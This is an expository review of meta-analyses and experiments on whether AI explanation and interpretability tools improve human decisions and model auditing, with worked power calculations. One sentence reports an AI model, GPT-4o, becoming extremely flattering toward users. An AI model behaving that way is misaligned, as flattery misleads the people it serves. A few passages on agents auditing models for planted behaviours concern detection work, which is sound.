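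## What the pooled studies show

Most experiments on explanation tools are too small to detect a modest benefit, and their results often conflict. A meta-analysis averages many experiments to get a more precise estimate than any single one. Researchers have mainly pooled experiments on people who make decisions with an AI's advice, so the results provide little evidence about whether the tools help developers find faults or help auditors assess language models.

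### Putting different experiments on one scale

Experiments differ in their tasks and in how much people's scores vary. Researchers therefore usually convert each result into a standardised mean difference,

d = (M₁ − M₀) / s,

where M₁ is the average score with explanations, M₀ is the average score in the comparison arm, and s is the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between people in the same arm. Many use Hedges' g, which is slightly smaller than d in small samples to correct an upward bias.

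*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), an early synthesis, includes the income task from Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment. People averaged 73% with explanations and 70% with the AI's prediction alone. The standard deviation was 10.6 points, so the standardised difference is 3/10.6, or 0.28.

In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues collected, standard deviations were mostly between about 5 and 15 percentage points. The next table converts two standardised differences back into points of accuracy.

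| Standard deviation of scores | A difference of 0.1 | A difference of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 points | 1 point | 5 points |
| 15 points | 1.5 points | 7.5 points |

The spread of scores depends partly on the length of the test. If everyone has a 70% chance of getting each question right, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points on a 20-question test and 6.5 on a 50-question test. The same 3-point gain would be 0.29 standard deviations on the short test and 0.46 on the long one.

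The analysis then takes a weighted average of these differences. In a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between experiments, each result gets the weight

w = 1 / (v + τ²),

where v is the uncertainty of that result (its sampling variance) and τ² is the variance of the true effects. Precise experiments count for more, but they can't dominate completely. In the synthesis by Schemmer and colleagues, one experiment with 312 people had a sampling variance about 19 times smaller than a comparison of 23 people, but received less than four times the weight.

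Meta-analyses also report I², the percentage of variation between results that sampling error does not account for. One common formula is

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q,

where k is the number of results and Q is the weighted sum of their squared distances from the average. If every experiment had the same true effect, Q would be about k − 1 and I² would be near zero. I² is only a proportion, though, so a high value doesn't tell us whether the true effects differ by one point or by twenty.

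### What explanations add to advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the largest synthesis on this question. It covers 33 studies from 27 articles and makes two comparisons.

| AI advice with explanations, compared with | Participants | Standardised difference | 95% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
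| AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |

Most of the benefit of advice with explanations comes from the advice. If accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, people given advice and explanations score about 5 points higher than people with no help, but only about 1 point higher than people given the same advice without explanations.

Schemmer and colleagues had reached a similar estimate from nine articles. Adding explanations to AI advice raised accuracy by 0.07 standard deviations, but with only 999 observations the confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30. Their prediction interval, the range in which they would expect the true effect of a new study to fall, ran from −0.59 to 0.74. If the standard deviation were 10 points, explanations might therefore lower accuracy by about 6 points in one setting and raise it by about 7 in another.

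The two syntheses define an explanation differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as an explanation, while Haag counted it as part of the AI's advice. Haag's baseline therefore includes some experiments that showed people only a prediction and others that also showed the AI's confidence, and a baseline with confidence scores is harder to improve on.

Haag's estimate of 0.09 combines 68 comparisons, many of them from the same experiments. When several comparisons share a control group, the analysis splits that group among them, but it otherwise treats the comparisons as independent. Arms that share a task and an AI tend to give similar results, so the reported interval is probably somewhat too narrow. It starts at 0.01, so a slightly wider interval would include zero.

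Five of the comparisons account for most of the disagreement between results. Without them, the average is 0.10 and I² falls from 50% to 15%. The average is therefore not due to a few extreme results, but those results may be the most useful to study, because they could come from settings where explanations really do help or harm people a lot.

Haag found no significant difference between kinds of explanation (p = 0.49). The estimated effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe a change to the input that would alter the prediction. The intervals for examples and counterfactuals extend about 0.2 in either direction, so one kind could still be moderately better than another.

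Explanations can raise average accuracy slightly without making people better at judging the AI. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007). The share of wrong advice they overruled fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, but this difference could be due to chance. If both estimates are accurate, explanations would raise people's accuracy by 3.3 percentage points with an AI that is right 80% of the time, and by 1.2 points with one that is right half the time.

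### Weaker studies report larger benefits

Averaging many flawed experiments can give a precise but wrong answer. Haag therefore rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that its design, conduct or reporting distorted the result. The rating tool, a standard one for randomised trials, covers criteria such as how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they left anyone out afterwards. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk.

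The added effect of explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias (interval −0.04 to 0.14), 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies (0.11 to 0.45). The effect differed significantly between these groups (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the average was 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15).

That last result is no longer statistically significant, but the estimate has barely changed. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the average gain in accuracy is probably between 0 and 1.5 points, whether or not the high-risk studies are included.

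Four studies are too few to show that poor methods caused the larger effects, since those studies may also have used easier tasks or better explanations. Haag also rated studies leniently, keeping a study in the low-risk group if its only problem was the lack of a published analysis plan, because many fields rarely use such plans. Without a plan, readers can't tell whether researchers measured several outcomes and reported the most favourable.

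The pattern did not appear in the comparison with no help, where low-risk studies had the larger effect (0.62, compared with 0.37 for studies with some concerns). Poor methods may matter more when the true effect is small, because a modest distortion can then make up most of the result.

### Which experiments the average leaves out

To make the studies comparable, Haag excluded several common designs:

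- within-subjects experiments, in which the same people worked with and without explanations;
- outcomes that could not be expressed as right or wrong decisions;
- explanations that people saw only after a task, to help them learn for the next one;
- tasks in which people predicted the model's output;
- experiments without a suitable control group, which ruled out 82 articles.

These rules leave out designs like the fraud experiments, in which the same analysts worked in every arm, and the house-price experiments, in which people estimated an amount. The average also covers only accuracy, so a tool that let people reach the same decisions in half the time would count as having no effect.

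### Synergy is a different question

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known synthesis of research on human-AI decisions. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The aim was to test whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), a gain that Vaccaro and colleagues call human augmentation. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an average synergy of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). If only accuracy mattered, it would have been better on average to let the stronger of the two decide alone.

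The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Synergy averaged 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, and −0.54 when the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, in which people did different tasks with help from an AI that was equally accurate on each.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Synergy |
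|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Another likely reason is that people made the final decision in over 95% of the systems studied. If the AI is much more accurate than the person, overruling it even occasionally will usually lower the score.

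Synergy doesn't measure what an explanation adds. Let H and A be the scores of the person and the AI alone, T their score together without an explanation, and T′ their score together with one. Then

T′ − max(H, A) = [T − max(H, A)] + [T′ − T].

The left side is the synergy with an explanation. The first bracket is the synergy without one, and the second is the explanation's added effect. The two brackets can have any combination of signs. Lai and Tan's heatmap raised people's accuracy by ten points, but they were still far less accurate than the AI. Bansal and colleagues found synergy on beer reviews with or without highlights.

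Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether explanations were a moderator, a feature of experiments that goes with larger or smaller effects. They found no significant relationship with either synergy or augmentation, and suggested that researchers might put less emphasis on explanations. But the experiments with explanations also differed from those without them in their tasks, users and AI systems, so the test could easily miss a small benefit. Haag's comparison with AI advice alone is better evidence on this question, because the people compared did the same task with the same AI.

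The AI systems in that synthesis were mostly older models that classify or predict. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore pooled experiments on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone, and among these, synergy averaged −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

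In this newer collection, AI systems that gave explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). These gains include the value of the AI's help itself, so they do not measure what explanations add. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and treat the association as a hypothesis for future experiments.

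*Beyond AI advice* (2026) re-analysed existing data using a rule in which a person judges each case without seeing the AI's advice, and a second person decides if the first person and the AI disagree. The rule was compared with people who had received AI advice with explanations in 16 study arms, including those of Bansal and colleagues and of Lai and Tan. It was more accurate in 11 arms, about equal in two and worse in three. The rule takes a second person's time whenever there is a disagreement, but it is another simple method that an explanation tool should have to beat.

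### Learning from the right answers

The poor average for synergy could partly reflect how researchers run their experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that people need outcome feedback. They have to learn the right answer after each case to find out when the AI tends to be wrong and which signs in its explanations to take seriously.

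Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 synthesis and estimated synergy separately for experiments with and without feedback. Only 10 of the papers included feedback during the main task, and a typical participant completed 30 cases in one session without practice.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Average synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, no feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
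| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

(These are Bayesian credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is right.)

Berger and colleagues estimated a difference of 0.60 between having and not having feedback in experiments with explanations, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. They found no evidence that feedback made a difference in experiments without explanations. They conclude that explanations improve synergy mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is.

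The negative result for explanations without feedback is fairly reliable as a description of those experiments. The positive result for explanations with feedback is much less certain, because its interval includes zero and it is based on only 24 effect sizes. Berger and colleagues list ten papers with feedback, only four of which also tested explanations.

One of the four is by Bansal and colleagues, who deliberately chose an AI about as accurate as its users. That choice makes synergy easier to achieve, with or without feedback. Berger and colleagues added each moderator from the 2024 synthesis to their analysis in turn, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. But adjusting for one feature at a time can't rule out that a combination of features explains the effect, especially with so few papers.

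Two of the four papers allow a more direct check of whether feedback makes explanations useful. Alufaisan et al. and Bansal et al. gave feedback in every arm and randomly assigned people to advice with or without explanations. If feedback makes explanations useful, the explanations should have raised accuracy, but neither team found a significant improvement. People may well have learned from the feedback, but explanations did not clearly help them do so.

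None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, and Berger and colleagues say plainly that their results are correlations. Testing their claim requires an experiment that randomises both explanations and feedback. If Y is the average score in each arm, the quantity of interest is

(Y with both − Y with feedback only) − (Y with explanations only − Y with neither).

This is the extra benefit of explanations when people also get feedback. It would be positive if feedback helped people learn to use explanations.

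### An experiment that varied both

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,511 people. Participants read about 12 couples who had met at a speed-dating event, the first two for practice. They estimated on their own how likely each couple was to want a second date, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction.

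The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six arms. Two arms gave no explanation, two explained which facts affected the model's output in general, and two explained which facts affected its output for the couple in question. One arm in each pair also told people the true outcome after each revised estimate.

Feedback made people follow the AI more, but explanations had no reliable effect on this. Neither improved accuracy by more than a modest amount. Two thirds of the people who got feedback also got explanations, so if combining the two had a large benefit, feedback should have looked much more effective than it did.

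Ahn and colleagues looked into why following the AI more had not led to much better estimates. With feedback, some people moved past the AI's estimate and others moved away from it. When people followed the AI and then learned that their own first estimate had been closer, they trusted the AI less on later couples. This can be a mistake, because an outcome that a good forecast gives a 70% chance will still fail to happen 30% of the time.

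The experiment was a hard test of the idea that people learn from feedback, because participants had only a dozen couples to learn from and one couple's decision is weak evidence of whether the AI's estimate was sensible. Berger and colleagues expect feedback to help less when it is noisy or delayed. In three studies with data on individual cases, they also found that people learned to follow a more accurate AI over time when they had informative signals.

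The claim has not yet been tested where it is most plausible, in a long series of cases with prompt and unambiguous answers. A factory can arrange this if a later test reveals which circuit boards were faulty. A court may have to wait two years to learn whether a defendant reoffends, and it won't learn what a defendant it kept in prison would have done if released.

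## Comparing the experiments: design choices and the value of single successes

The next table compares ten of the experiments, including some on developers and auditors, whom the meta-analyses mostly leave out.

| Study | Users | Task | Baseline | Outcome | With the tool, against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Laypeople | Pricing apartments | Same predictions, weights hidden | Error in the price | Similar on ordinary apartments, worse on odd ones |
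| Borowski and colleagues | People who knew vision networks | Predicting what activates a unit | Photographs | Correct choices | 82% against 92% |
| Lai and Tan | Online workers | Spotting fake hotel reviews | AI's verdict | Accuracy | 72.5% against 61.9% |
| Bansal and colleagues | Online workers | Judging beer reviews | AI's answer and confidence | Accuracy | 88% against 89% |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Three fraud analysts | Reviewing orders | AI's score | Revenue lost | 9.7–11.6% against 8.9% (not significant) |
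| Senoner and colleagues | Factory workers | Inspecting circuit boards | AI's score | Balanced accuracy | 96.3% against 88.6% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Hospital clinicians | Diagnosing respiratory failure | AI's ratings | Accuracy | 77.4% against 75.9% (not significant) |
| Kaur, Conrad and colleagues | Machine-learning practitioners | Answering questions about data and a model | Notebook without a built-in tool | Accuracy of answers | 17% lower with static plots |
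| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent | Finding planted behaviours | Chat alone | Success rate | Average change near zero for tools that look inside the model |
| Karvonen and colleagues | AI agent | Predicting the effect of an edit | Transcript alone | AUROC | 0.808–0.812 against 0.814 |

Only the hotel-review and circuit-board experiments found a clear benefit over the baseline listed in the table. In both, telling people how accurate the AI was might have helped about as much.

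### Four choices that changed a conclusion

The choice of baseline can reverse a result. Synthetic pictures of a network's units did better than no pictures but worse than photographs. The best alternative may not be an explanation, so a clinic that tests only explanations could miss it. *Beyond AI advice* includes data from expert dermatologists, who did no better with explained advice than with plain advice. Their accuracy rose by 3 percentage points when a second person settled their disagreements with the AI.

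The choice of measure matters as much. The fraud analysts' AI score appeared to help when judged by accuracy, but not when judged in dollars. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that explanations raised accuracy, but warns against taking this as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

Participants differ in how much room they have to improve. People who did barely better than chance on hotel reviews improved with almost any help, while people who were already good at judging beer reviews did not improve with highlights.

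Most experiments give people little chance to learn. Berger and colleagues cite a survey of 124 studies of AI-assisted decisions, only six of which told participants the right answers. They also re-examined ten papers that did give such feedback, and found that only three tracked how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. The others reported an average over all cases, so a tool that confused people at first and helped them later could appear to have no effect.

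### Two tools for looking inside language models

Two tools from 2026 show how much the comparison group matters. Both are meant to make research on language model internals accessible to non-specialists.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application with three pages. One has heatmaps of the words that influenced a model's output, one places the user's prompt on a map of known kinds of task, and one draws a graph of internal features. A second AI model describes each picture in words.

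Eighteen computer science undergraduates used all three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. Novices got 95% right, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was not significant (0.30, p = 0.23), and Eidt and Feldhus conclude that ELIA reduced barriers to comprehension across experience levels.

The data can't support that conclusion. With 18 people, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.7, so experience could matter a great deal. An experiment would need about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30. The questions were also too easy for experts to score noticeably higher, since 95% on nine questions is less than half a question short of full marks. Nobody answered the questions without ELIA, so the novices might have scored 95% anyway. The students' ratings do give some evidence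 that they liked the map and the graph more than the heatmaps (p = 0.006).

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised comparison in *PatchLens*. PatchLens lets people use two research techniques, the logit lens and activation patching, in a web browser. The logit lens was also among the auditing tools. Activation patching copies internal activity from one prompt to another. For example, a user can drag activity from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower onto one about the Colosseum, which changes the model's answer from Rome to Paris.

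The researchers randomly assigned people with no formal background in AI to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an established interactive guide to how language models are built. Sixty-one people remained in the analysis. PatchLens users averaged 7.44 right answers on a 13-question test afterwards, and Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.66, a difference of −1.22 (95% interval: −2.78 to 0.34).

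With that many people, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of 2.20 questions or more. Lincroft and colleagues therefore don't claim that one tool taught more or that the two were equal. They can, however, rule out a PatchLens advantage of more than about a third of a question. Transformer Explainer stayed ahead when they varied two of their own choices, though the gap fell to 0.91 when they dropped a question that used a term PatchLens doesn't teach, and to 0.54 when they restored six people they had excluded.

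Other measures favoured PatchLens. Its users reported less mental effort (p = 0.009), and 21 of 32 wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29. They rated their understanding slightly higher (3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30), although that difference could be due to chance. Researchers who relied on engagement or self-rated understanding could easily have concluded that PatchLens helped people learn more.

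This experiment also had no arm without a tool, and it had no test beforehand, so it can't show whether either tool taught people anything. Lincroft and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that did have such an arm. In that experiment, performance on the questions about language models declined in every group, including the one with no tutorial.

### How many people an experiment needs

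The gap between PatchLens and Transformer Explainer is about 0.4 standard deviations. To find how many people are needed to detect a difference of that size, suppose each arm has n people whose scores have standard deviation σ, and the tool's true effect is δ, or d = δ/σ in standard deviations. The standard error of the difference in mean scores between the arms is then σ√(2/n).

A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of getting one, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that. So

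δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n),

which rearranges to

n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

| Effect | d | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no help (Haag's average) | 0.52 | 58 |
| PatchLens against Transformer Explainer | 0.40 | 98 |
| Explained advice against the same advice alone (Haag's average) | 0.09 | about 1,940 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. An experiment large enough to show that explained advice beats no help is therefore far too small to isolate the smaller effect of the explanation itself.

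Few experiments come close to the last figure. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites Caine's finding that the median user study at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, had 20 participants. If researchers split 20 people into two arms, they could reliably detect only effects of about 1.25 standard deviations or more. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is a gain of more than 12 points.

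Reading only the significant results of small experiments also gives a badly distorted picture of the effect. If the true effect is 0.09 and each arm has 50 people, the result will be significant about 7% of the time. A significant estimate must be at least 0.39 in either direction, more than four times the true effect, and about one in nine significant estimates will have the wrong sign.

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers that reported user studies of explanations. They found that 88% gave no reason for their sample size and 68% drew conclusions beyond the population studied, such as claims about people or users in general. The papers that generalised in this way did not clearly have larger samples than the others. The test was strict, because one unqualified sentence was enough for a paper to count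 as generalising.

The number of participants needed also depends on the task. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023) used pilot data to calculate that it needed 55 people per arm to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. (The formula gives 63.) In that task, 0.5 standard deviations corresponded to 10 percentage points of accuracy. A gain of one percentage point would be only 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 6,300 people per arm. *OpenHEXAI* (2024) reports that, based on the differences between six conditions in its own pilot-like benchmark, a study would need 154 people with one dataset and 22,395 with another.

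### More answers from each person

Researchers can reduce the noise by giving each person more cases. If people's underlying abilities have standard deviation σ_b, and someone with success rate p answers k questions, the variance of the scores is roughly

σ_b² + p(1 − p)/k.

Asking more questions shrinks only the second term. For the next table, we assume that people answer 70% of questions correctly on average, that their abilities have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that the tool raises their accuracy by one percentage point.

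| Questions per person | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 2,000 |
| 50 | about 1,050 |
| 200 | about 560 |
| Unlimited | about 390 |

Asking 50 questions instead of 20 nearly halves the number of people an experiment needs, but adding questions cannot make up for having only a handful of participants.

Researchers sometimes analyse the data as if every answer came from a different person. If answers from the same person have correlation ρ, then n people who each answer k questions provide only as much information as

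nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent answers. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on photographs of meals, 19 people who saw unexplained recommendations gave 456 answers. If ρ were 0.1, these would be worth about 138 independent ones.

When everyone judges the same few items, the result may depend on those items, just as a result from three analysts may depend on those analysts. Lincroft and colleagues used a model that accounted for variation among both people and questions.

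A within-subjects design can reduce the required sample much further. If people's scores with and without the tool correlate at 0.5, detecting an effect of 0.09 takes about 970 people in total, compared with about 3,880 in a design with two separate arms. This holds only if the first condition doesn't affect scores in the second.

Testing several tools at once also raises the chance of a false positive. If researchers run independent tests of five useless tools at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With twenty tests it is 64%. Researchers can guard against this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. For five tests, that raises the requirement from 15.7/d² to about 23.4/d² people per arm, an increase of roughly 50%. Naming one main comparison in advance requires no extra participants.

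### Gains and losses behind an average

Even a huge experiment may not reveal how many people a tool harms. In the imaginary group of ten users, two gained and two lost, but the average would be the same if the tool did nothing. Random assignment gives the success rates p₀ without the tool and p₁ with it, and these show only that the share it harms lies between

max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

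Lai and Tan's heatmap raised accuracy from 61.9% to 72.5%. By this formula, it could have turned between 0% and 27.5% of judgements from right to wrong.

Researchers can narrow the range by comparing groups, such as novices and experts, but detecting a difference between two equal groups' effects takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. Each group's effect is estimated from only half the data, and the difference between the two estimates includes the errors in both. An experiment that needs 116 people to detect an average effect of 0.52 would need about 460 to detect that the tool helps novices by 0.52 more than experts.

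Researchers also have to choose the groups in advance. If they search through age, experience, confidence and a dozen other traits afterwards, one will probably seem to predict who benefits. Experiments with AI agents have an advantage because researchers can rerun the same agent on the same case many times, with and without the tool, and estimate the effect for each case.

### Whether participants could have known the best answer

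In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (CHI 2025), Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers should not call participants' decisions flawed unless they gave participants enough information to work out the best ones. They illustrate the problem with an imaginary study in which participants decide whether to book flights with help from a model that predicts delays. Participants learn that the model is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are late. When participants with explanations follow more of the model's wrong predictions, the study's researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

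To see why the missing figure matters, suppose the model correctly classifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, its warnings are right 80% of the time. If one flight in ten is late, then out of 100 flights it gives 8 correct warnings and 18 false ones, so its warnings are right only 31% of the time. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and people know nothing else about the flight, they should follow the warning in the first case and ignore it in the second. The participants in the imaginary study can't tell which case they are in. They also see a confidence score, but aren't told exactly what it measures.

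Of the 39 studies that Hullman and colleagues checked, seven gave participants in every arm enough information to identify the best choice, three did so in only some arms, and 25 did not. The other four reported too little to tell. Only seven of the 39 used the same scoring rule to judge decisions and to pay participants.

When a study gives enough information, people may still fall short because they start with the wrong idea of how common each outcome is (prior loss), misread the display (receiver loss), draw the wrong conclusion from it (updating loss), or know the odds and still choose badly (optimisation loss). They may also have misunderstood the task. The first fraud experiment could be an example of prior loss, because its share of fraud was artificially high.

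Hullman and colleagues argue for telling professionals even what they already know, because otherwise the experiment also tests whether participants' beliefs happen to match the researchers' data. One remedy is to record each person's own prediction before showing the AI's, and to count that prediction as part of the information available.

None of this undermines a randomised estimate of an average effect, which compares the arms with each other and not with an ideal decision.

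### Should single successes guide the field?

Research on how neural networks work internally still relies heavily on striking examples. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that this reliance has produced illusory progress. A vivid picture can give a strong feeling of understanding even if it misrepresents the network. Researchers who inspect pictures by eye may also unintentionally pick the ones that fit their theory.

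Leavitt and Morcos's main example is the heatmap, which in earlier tests often barely changed when researchers randomised the network. A simple edge-finding program that used no information about the network often produced similar pictures. The heatmaps looked sensible because people notice edges too. Leavitt and Morcos accept that intuition is a necessary starting point, but they want researchers to turn it into claims that tests could disprove, compare methods with a baseline, and run controlled experiments with people.

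Hand-picked examples can also lead researchers to adopt the wrong tools. For example, tool A might change users' scores by 0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between cases, while tool B adds 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If the effects follow a bell curve and each developer shows the best of 20 cases, A's example will show a gain of about 19 points and B's about 11. Researchers who compare the tools by these examples will choose A, even though only B helps on average.

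In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue for a larger role for examples. They point out that young sciences are often qualitative, and that biologists had to discover cells before anyone could count white blood cells. Numbers can mislead when researchers don't yet know what to measure. Summary statistics made one way of training sparse autoencoders look promising to Olah and Jermyn's own team, until the researchers inspected the features and found that the statistics had misled them.

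They propose looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise or a product of the instrument. Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope has such a pattern. It would show something real even if Hooke had examined hundreds of dull specimens and left them out.

Researchers who take this view study a network much as a biologist studies an organism, and judge claims about it by whether experiments could refute them. In one such experiment, done without users, replacing a model's Texas features with California ones changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento. If the answer had not changed, that would have counted against the researchers' claim about those features.

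The two sides agree more than they seem to, since both want claims that could turn out false. Olah and Jermyn themselves say that some heatmaps look striking mostly because they copy the structure of the original image. Their argument also applies better to discoveries than to tools, because claims about usefulness still need a comparison. Hooke's drawing is excellent evidence that cells exist, but it doesn't show that doctors make better diagnoses with a microscope than without one.

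In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make usefulness a central standard. They call work actionable if it leads to decisions outside interpretability research that people would not otherwise have made, so the definition itself includes a baseline. They want researchers to specify what action a finding supports and then test whether that action works. They criticise researchers for "grading on a curve", or comparing interpretability methods only with one another, when ordinary prompting or further training might work better. They also cite Casper's argument that weak evaluation holds back practical tools.

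Orgad and colleagues don't want every project to meet this standard at once. They accept David Bau's argument that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful, so some research should follow curiosity. They cite findings that became useful only later, such as those from studies of induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue patterns from its prompt. These studies influenced the design of Mamba, a different kind of model.

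Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, also cites induction heads and work from 2013 in which visualising networks helped researchers find a better image classifier. The average result across users hardly matters for discoveries like these, because once researchers have tested an improved design, everyone can use it, including people who would learn nothing from the original visualisations.

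But Potts defines interpretability very broadly, to include even informal analysis of how models learn and behave. On that definition, it would be surprising if interpretability had never led to an improvement, and we learn little about any particular tool from the claim that it has. There is also no record of what the researchers in these examples would have found by other means.

Potts concedes that interpretability still had no safety success story in August 2025. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used an analysis of the model's internal activity. Potts would rely mainly on behavioural tests for now and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

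### When one success is enough

Some tasks need only one person to succeed. If 20 investigators look for a serious fault in a model and one finds it, the developer can fix it for everybody. Suppose each investigator independently has probability p of finding it. The chance that at least one of m investigators does is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

If 20 investigators each independently have a 2% chance of finding something, the chance that at least one of them does is 33%. If a tool raises each investigator's chance to 10%, the group's chance rises to 88%. That is a gain of 8 percentage points for each investigator and 55 for the group, even though an average of 18 of the 20 investigators with the tool would still find nothing.

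This is a good reason to value tools that usually fail, but experiments still need a baseline. The calculation depends on both success rates, and neither can be estimated from a single success. An experiment would need about 135 investigations per arm to distinguish 2% from 10% reliably. The benefit also almost disappears on easier tasks, because if each investigator would succeed 20% of the time without the tool, the group already has a 99% chance of at least one success.

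Using more investigators is an alternative to using a better tool. About 104 people without the tool would have the same 88% chance as 20 people with it. Hiring that many experts would be expensive, but running AI agents is not. In the work by Karvonen and colleagues, a complete investigation of one odd behaviour cost about $1 to $2 with Claude Opus, and cheaper models produced successful investigations for less than a tenth of that. At those prices, the benefit of a tool has to be compared with the benefit of running the agent again.

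This strategy works because the tool's suggestions are easy to check. If a tool suggests that a parameter's name caused a coding error, an investigator can rename the parameter, rerun the model and count the errors. It hardly matters that most of the tool's suggestions are wrong, as long as someone tests them.

The strategy can fail because investigators may all miss the same faults, for example when they all use the same tool. If pⱼ is the chance that one investigator finds fault j, the chance that at least one of m investigators finds the fault is the average of 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ᵐ over the possible faults. This can be much lower than the value the formula gives for the average pⱼ.

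| Chance that one investigator finds a fault | Average | Chance that at least one of 20 does |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool, 2% for every fault | 2% | 33% |
| With the tool, 10% for every fault | 10% | 88% |
| With the tool, 20% for half the faults and 0% for the rest | 10% | 49% |
| With the tool, 100% for a tenth of the faults and 0% for the rest | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the tool makes the average investigator five times as successful but the group less likely to find the fault. This could happen if the tool draws everyone away from methods that would have found other faults. Something similar happened in AuditBench, where agents that read another program's reports questioned the model less and pursued the reports' themes. A sensible team would give the tool to only some of its members. To measure a tool's value to a team, researchers should test many faults with several investigators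 on each, and publish the success rate for each fault.

False alarms also have to be checked. Suppose each investigator produces five false leads with the tool and one without it, so a team of 20 has 80 more to check. For the 55-point increase in the chance of finding the fault to justify those checks, finding it must be worth at least 147 times as much as avoiding one check. A serious security flaw easily meets that threshold if a check means rerunning a prompt, but many faults won't if each check takes a week of an engineer's time or delays a release.

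If nobody can check the answers, having many investigators no longer helps. Twenty investigators might give twenty different explanations of why a model declined to do something harmful, only one of them correct. A developer who can't tell which is correct and picks at random has a one-in-twenty chance of choosing it. Similarly, one doctor's correct diagnosis doesn't help another doctor's patient, so a hospital that buys an explanation tool needs to know its average effect.
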